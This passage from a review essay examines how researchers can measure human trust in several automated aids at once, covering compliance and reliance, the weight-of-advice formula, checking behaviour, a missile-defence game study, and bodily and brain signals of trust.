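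A researcher who compared two such aids by compliance alone would conclude that people trusted the miss-prone one more. Reliance alone would suggest the opposite, and the trust ratings would suggest no difference. If people's trust in an aid's alarms is separate from their trust in its silence, as Chancey and colleagues proposed, their behaviour showed a distinction that their ratings of the whole aid did not show.

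Delegation shows which aid an operator prefers, but not how much she trusts the others. Suppose she can give a task to an aid she trusts at 90 out of 100 or to one she trusts at 85. She may choose the first every time, so her choices would look the same as if she thought the second useless. She may also keep the task because she trusts herself more than either aid. A researcher could learn more by offering her each aid on its own and asking how confident she is in doing the task by hand.

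Whether a fast or a slow response suggests trust depends on what the person is responding to. Kohn and colleagues report that researchers take a quick decision to follow a recommendation as a sign of trust, but take a slow reaction as a sign of trust when the automation fails, because someone who was depending on the machine is less ready to step in. The evidence on reaction times is mixed even for one machine. With several machines, an operator may be slow to answer a temperature alarm only because she is still dealing with a pressure alarm.

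### Changing an answer after advice

An operator can agree with an aid without following it. Suppose each reading is either normal or faulty, the operator judges 80% of readings correctly on her own, and her errors are independent of the aids' errors. If she ignores two aids, one 90% accurate and the other 60% accurate, she will still agree with the first on 74% of readings (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and with the second on 56%. A researcher who looked only at agreement rates could wrongly conclude that she follows the more accurate aid more.

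Researchers can see whether advice changes people's answers by asking for one answer before the advice and another after it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice, 20 of which used this method. Sixteen experiments recorded the accuracy of the final decisions, eight recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often they switched to its answer. Nine measured trust with a questionnaire. The review included only experiments with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so questionnaires may be more common in the wider field.

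Raees and Papangelis argue that agreement and switching don't show whether a person was right to follow the advice. Ten of the experiments used a better measure, which is how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Nine also measured how often people kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. These measures are a close behavioural equivalent of calibration. A researcher could calculate them for each adviser, though the review's formulas are written for a single AI system. Most of the experiments also studied one-off interactions, which can't show how people treat one adviser after a different one has failed.

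When answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first answer}|}$$

(The review's appendix has this fraction inverted.) If the operator first estimates a tank's temperature at 50 °C, an aid gives 60 °C, and she settles on 55 °C, the weight is 0.5.

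With two advisers, a single answer can't show whose advice she used. Suppose one aid says 60 °C, the other says 70 °C, and she moves from 50 °C to 60 °C. She may have adopted the first aid's figure or gone halfway towards the second's. Over many readings, a researcher can estimate a separate weight for each aid from

$$\text{final} - \text{first} = w_1(\text{advice}_1 - \text{first}) + w_2(\text{advice}_2 - \text{first}) + \text{error}$$

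This works only if the aids disagree often and by varying amounts. The weights also depend on how sure she was of her first answer, so a low weight may reflect confidence in that answer rather than distrust of the aid.

### Three reasons to check a reliable aid

Researchers often treat checking as a sign of distrust. In the milk plant experiments, Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. But people can also check less because they have less time. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which a harder main task led people to both look at the automation less and trust it less.

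When one source fails, a person may check another more often without trusting it less. Suppose the plant's temperature aid starts to fail. The pressure aid still works, but the operator now checks it ten times an hour instead of four. She may trust the pressure aid less, or she may have become more cautious about everything, including her own work. She may also be walking over to the gauges to check the temperature and reading the pressure while she is there.

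| What a researcher could measure | If she trusts the pressure aid less | If she is more cautious in general | If only her routine has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the pressure aid | More | More | More |
| Trust rating for the pressure aid | Lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Checks on a distant gauge that has no aid | Unchanged | More | Unchanged |
| Timing of the extra pressure checks | Often after the pressure aid acts | At any time | Just after temperature checks |

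The researcher can use the trust rating to tell distrust from caution or a new routine, and checks on the distant gauge to tell caution from a new routine. The timing of each check helps confirm the answer. If more than one explanation is true, the researcher should see a mixture of these patterns.

Making checks take longer would provide another test. Kohn and colleagues mention an experiment that imposed a 30-second penalty for verifying the automation's work. If reading the pressure gauge took 30 seconds, an operator who had only been glancing at it would probably stop. An operator who doubted the pressure aid would have a reason to keep checking, though perhaps less often.

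In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tracked the eyes of 96 people as they monitored three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. People looked at all three about equally and caught each display's failures about equally well. The researchers take this as support for system-wide trust. But someone who scanned the displays in a fixed order would also look at them equally, even if she knew which was the least reliable.

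Gauge experiments that infer trust from agreement rates, such as the one by Geels and colleagues, have a similar weakness. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, measured trust as well as use. People monitored two drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they used and trusted the other one less, even though it was perfectly reliable. General caution or a new routine could explain the lower use, but neither easily explains the lower trust.

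### Working with one agent at a time

Behaviour is easier to link to trust in a particular source when only one source is present. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people played a video game in which they defended cities from missiles. An agent aimed the gun, but players could take over the aiming at any time, and only they could fire.

Each player worked with four imperfect agents, one after another. Two were fairly reliable and hit about 70% of the missiles when tested without a player, while the other two hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent was predictable because its aim was always off in the same direction, such as too high and to the right. The other's errors had no consistent direction. Players also worked with a flawless agent and, separately, played alone.

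Players had three 90-second rounds with each agent. After each round they rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11. The table shows average ratings, the average time players spent steering, and their workload scores.

| Agent | Trust | Seconds steering | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 10.61 | 1.0 | 4.79 |
| Reliable, predictable | 7.82 | 5.3 | 9.64 |
| Reliable, unpredictable | 6.28 | 10.6 | 11.57 |
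| Unreliable, predictable | 2.16 | 24.2 | 14.62 |
| Unreliable, unpredictable | 2.17 | 27.7 | 15.47 |
| None | – | 25.1 | – |

Predictable errors raised trust in a reliable agent but made no difference to trust in an unreliable one. The more time people spent steering, the less they trusted the agent (a correlation of −0.80), so a log of who was steering would have been a good guide to which agents people trusted.

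Steering time might not be a good guide to which people trusted a given agent. Its correlation with trust pools all the agents, which differed greatly in quality, so it could be strong even if trusting and distrustful players steered for equally long with any one agent. Steering time also depends on how much correction the aim needs. Players steered for about as long with the unreliable agents as they did alone, and anyone who sees the gun pointing the wrong way has to move it, whatever they think of the agent.

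Every player rated every agent three times, so an analysis of these data could estimate how much of the variation in trust comes from the player, the agent and the pairing. It would have to account for the rounds getting harder. It still couldn't show how players would divide their trust between two agents working side by side.

### Signals from the body

A researcher can attribute a bodily signal to a particular source only if the signal is time-locked to that source, or measured from the moment the source acts. If a temperature alarm sounds and a pressure alarm follows five seconds later, a heart rate averaged over the next 20 seconds would reflect both.

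*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that studies disagree about whether bodily signals match trust ratings partly because they measure the signals at different times. In a study of a self-driving golf cart, researchers measured heart rate over the 20 seconds after an incident and found little match with ratings or behaviour. In a study of automated parking, eye movements recorded in real time did match, and people spent longer watching the system they trusted less.

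Heart rate may also reflect stress or workload rather than trust. In the missile game, workload correlated with trust almost as strongly as steering time did (−0.73), so a signal that measured only effort could have been mistaken for a measure of trust. But that signal would have differed between the two unreliable agents, because players found the unpredictable one more demanding, even though they trusted both equally little.

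One person may rely on a machine because she thinks it trustworthy and another despite her doubts, yet the two act identically. Partly for this reason, Stites and colleagues looked for a signal of trust in the brain.

In one experiment, 24 people watched what they believed was a machine-learning model identify letters as S or H. The model was right 60% of the time in some blocks of trials and 90% in others. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and averaged the recordings that followed each kind of answer. This method measures timing precisely but needs many repetitions. Even the 90% model made 16 errors in each block of 160 trials, whereas a good industrial aid might take years to make that many.

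The recordings showed a larger positive voltage about half a second after the more reliable model gave a wrong answer than after it gave a right one. The difference was not significant for the less reliable model. Although people also trusted the more reliable model more, the signal probably reflects surprise rather than trust. That model's errors were rarer, and Stites and colleagues point out that the signal resembles the brain's known response to unexpected events.

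The signal's relation to trust also changed direction. Between models, a larger response went with higher trust, but between people the only significant correlation was negative (−0.49). In one of the blocks with the 60% model, people with larger responses to its errors trusted it less. The researchers tested 12 correlations and corrected for only some of those tests. An engineer who saw a large response in one operator wouldn't know whether it meant high or low trust.

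In some blocks, the model that was right 60% of the time overall was right 80% of the time with one letter and 40% with the other. On the questionnaire, people reported more trust in the model's function for the first letter, but their brain responses to errors did not differ between the letters.

Stites and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their brain study had no decision to make and nothing to lose. Chancey and colleagues argue that trust affects dependence on automation only when people have a clear choice and face some risk. The brain study therefore shows how people notice and evaluate a machine's errors, which is an early step towards trusting or distrusting it.

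The timing of a bodily signal can show what triggered a reaction, but not why the operator reacted that way. For example, an operator may be startled by the pressure alarm because the temperature aid has just failed. To test this, a researcher could compare her reactions to the pressure alarm before and after the failure, and compare both with her reactions to a harmless sound.

### Whether the attitude matters

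A researcher who studies behaviour could reply that safety depends on what people do. If the operator closes a valve whenever the temperature aid raises a false alarm, the plant loses production whether or not she trusts the aid. If she trusts it completely but still checks every alarm, her trust does little harm. By this standard, the separate voices in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues made little difference, since they changed trust but had no detectable effect on use.

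The case for recording dependence on each source is strong. Logs cover every action without interrupting anyone, and a plant manager can compare them with each aid's record to find which alarms operators wrongly follow and which they wrongly ignore. Trust ratings are an uncertain substitute, given the low average correlation that Patton and Wickens found, although the correlation can be much higher. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with 42 people, trust in an aid correlated with compliance at 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in the other.

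The argument doesn't support a single score, because a total compliance score for all three aids would hide the same differences as a single trust rating. It also applies best to situations that have already occurred many times. If the temperature aid has never sounded during an emergency shutdown, there is no behaviour to record, and the operator's opinion of it may be the best available evidence.

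Her reasons also determine what will change her behaviour. If she follows the temperature aid's alarms because she believes them, showing her its errors may help. If she follows them because she has no time to check, she needs less work or a quicker way to check, and telling her about the errors may only make her more anxious.
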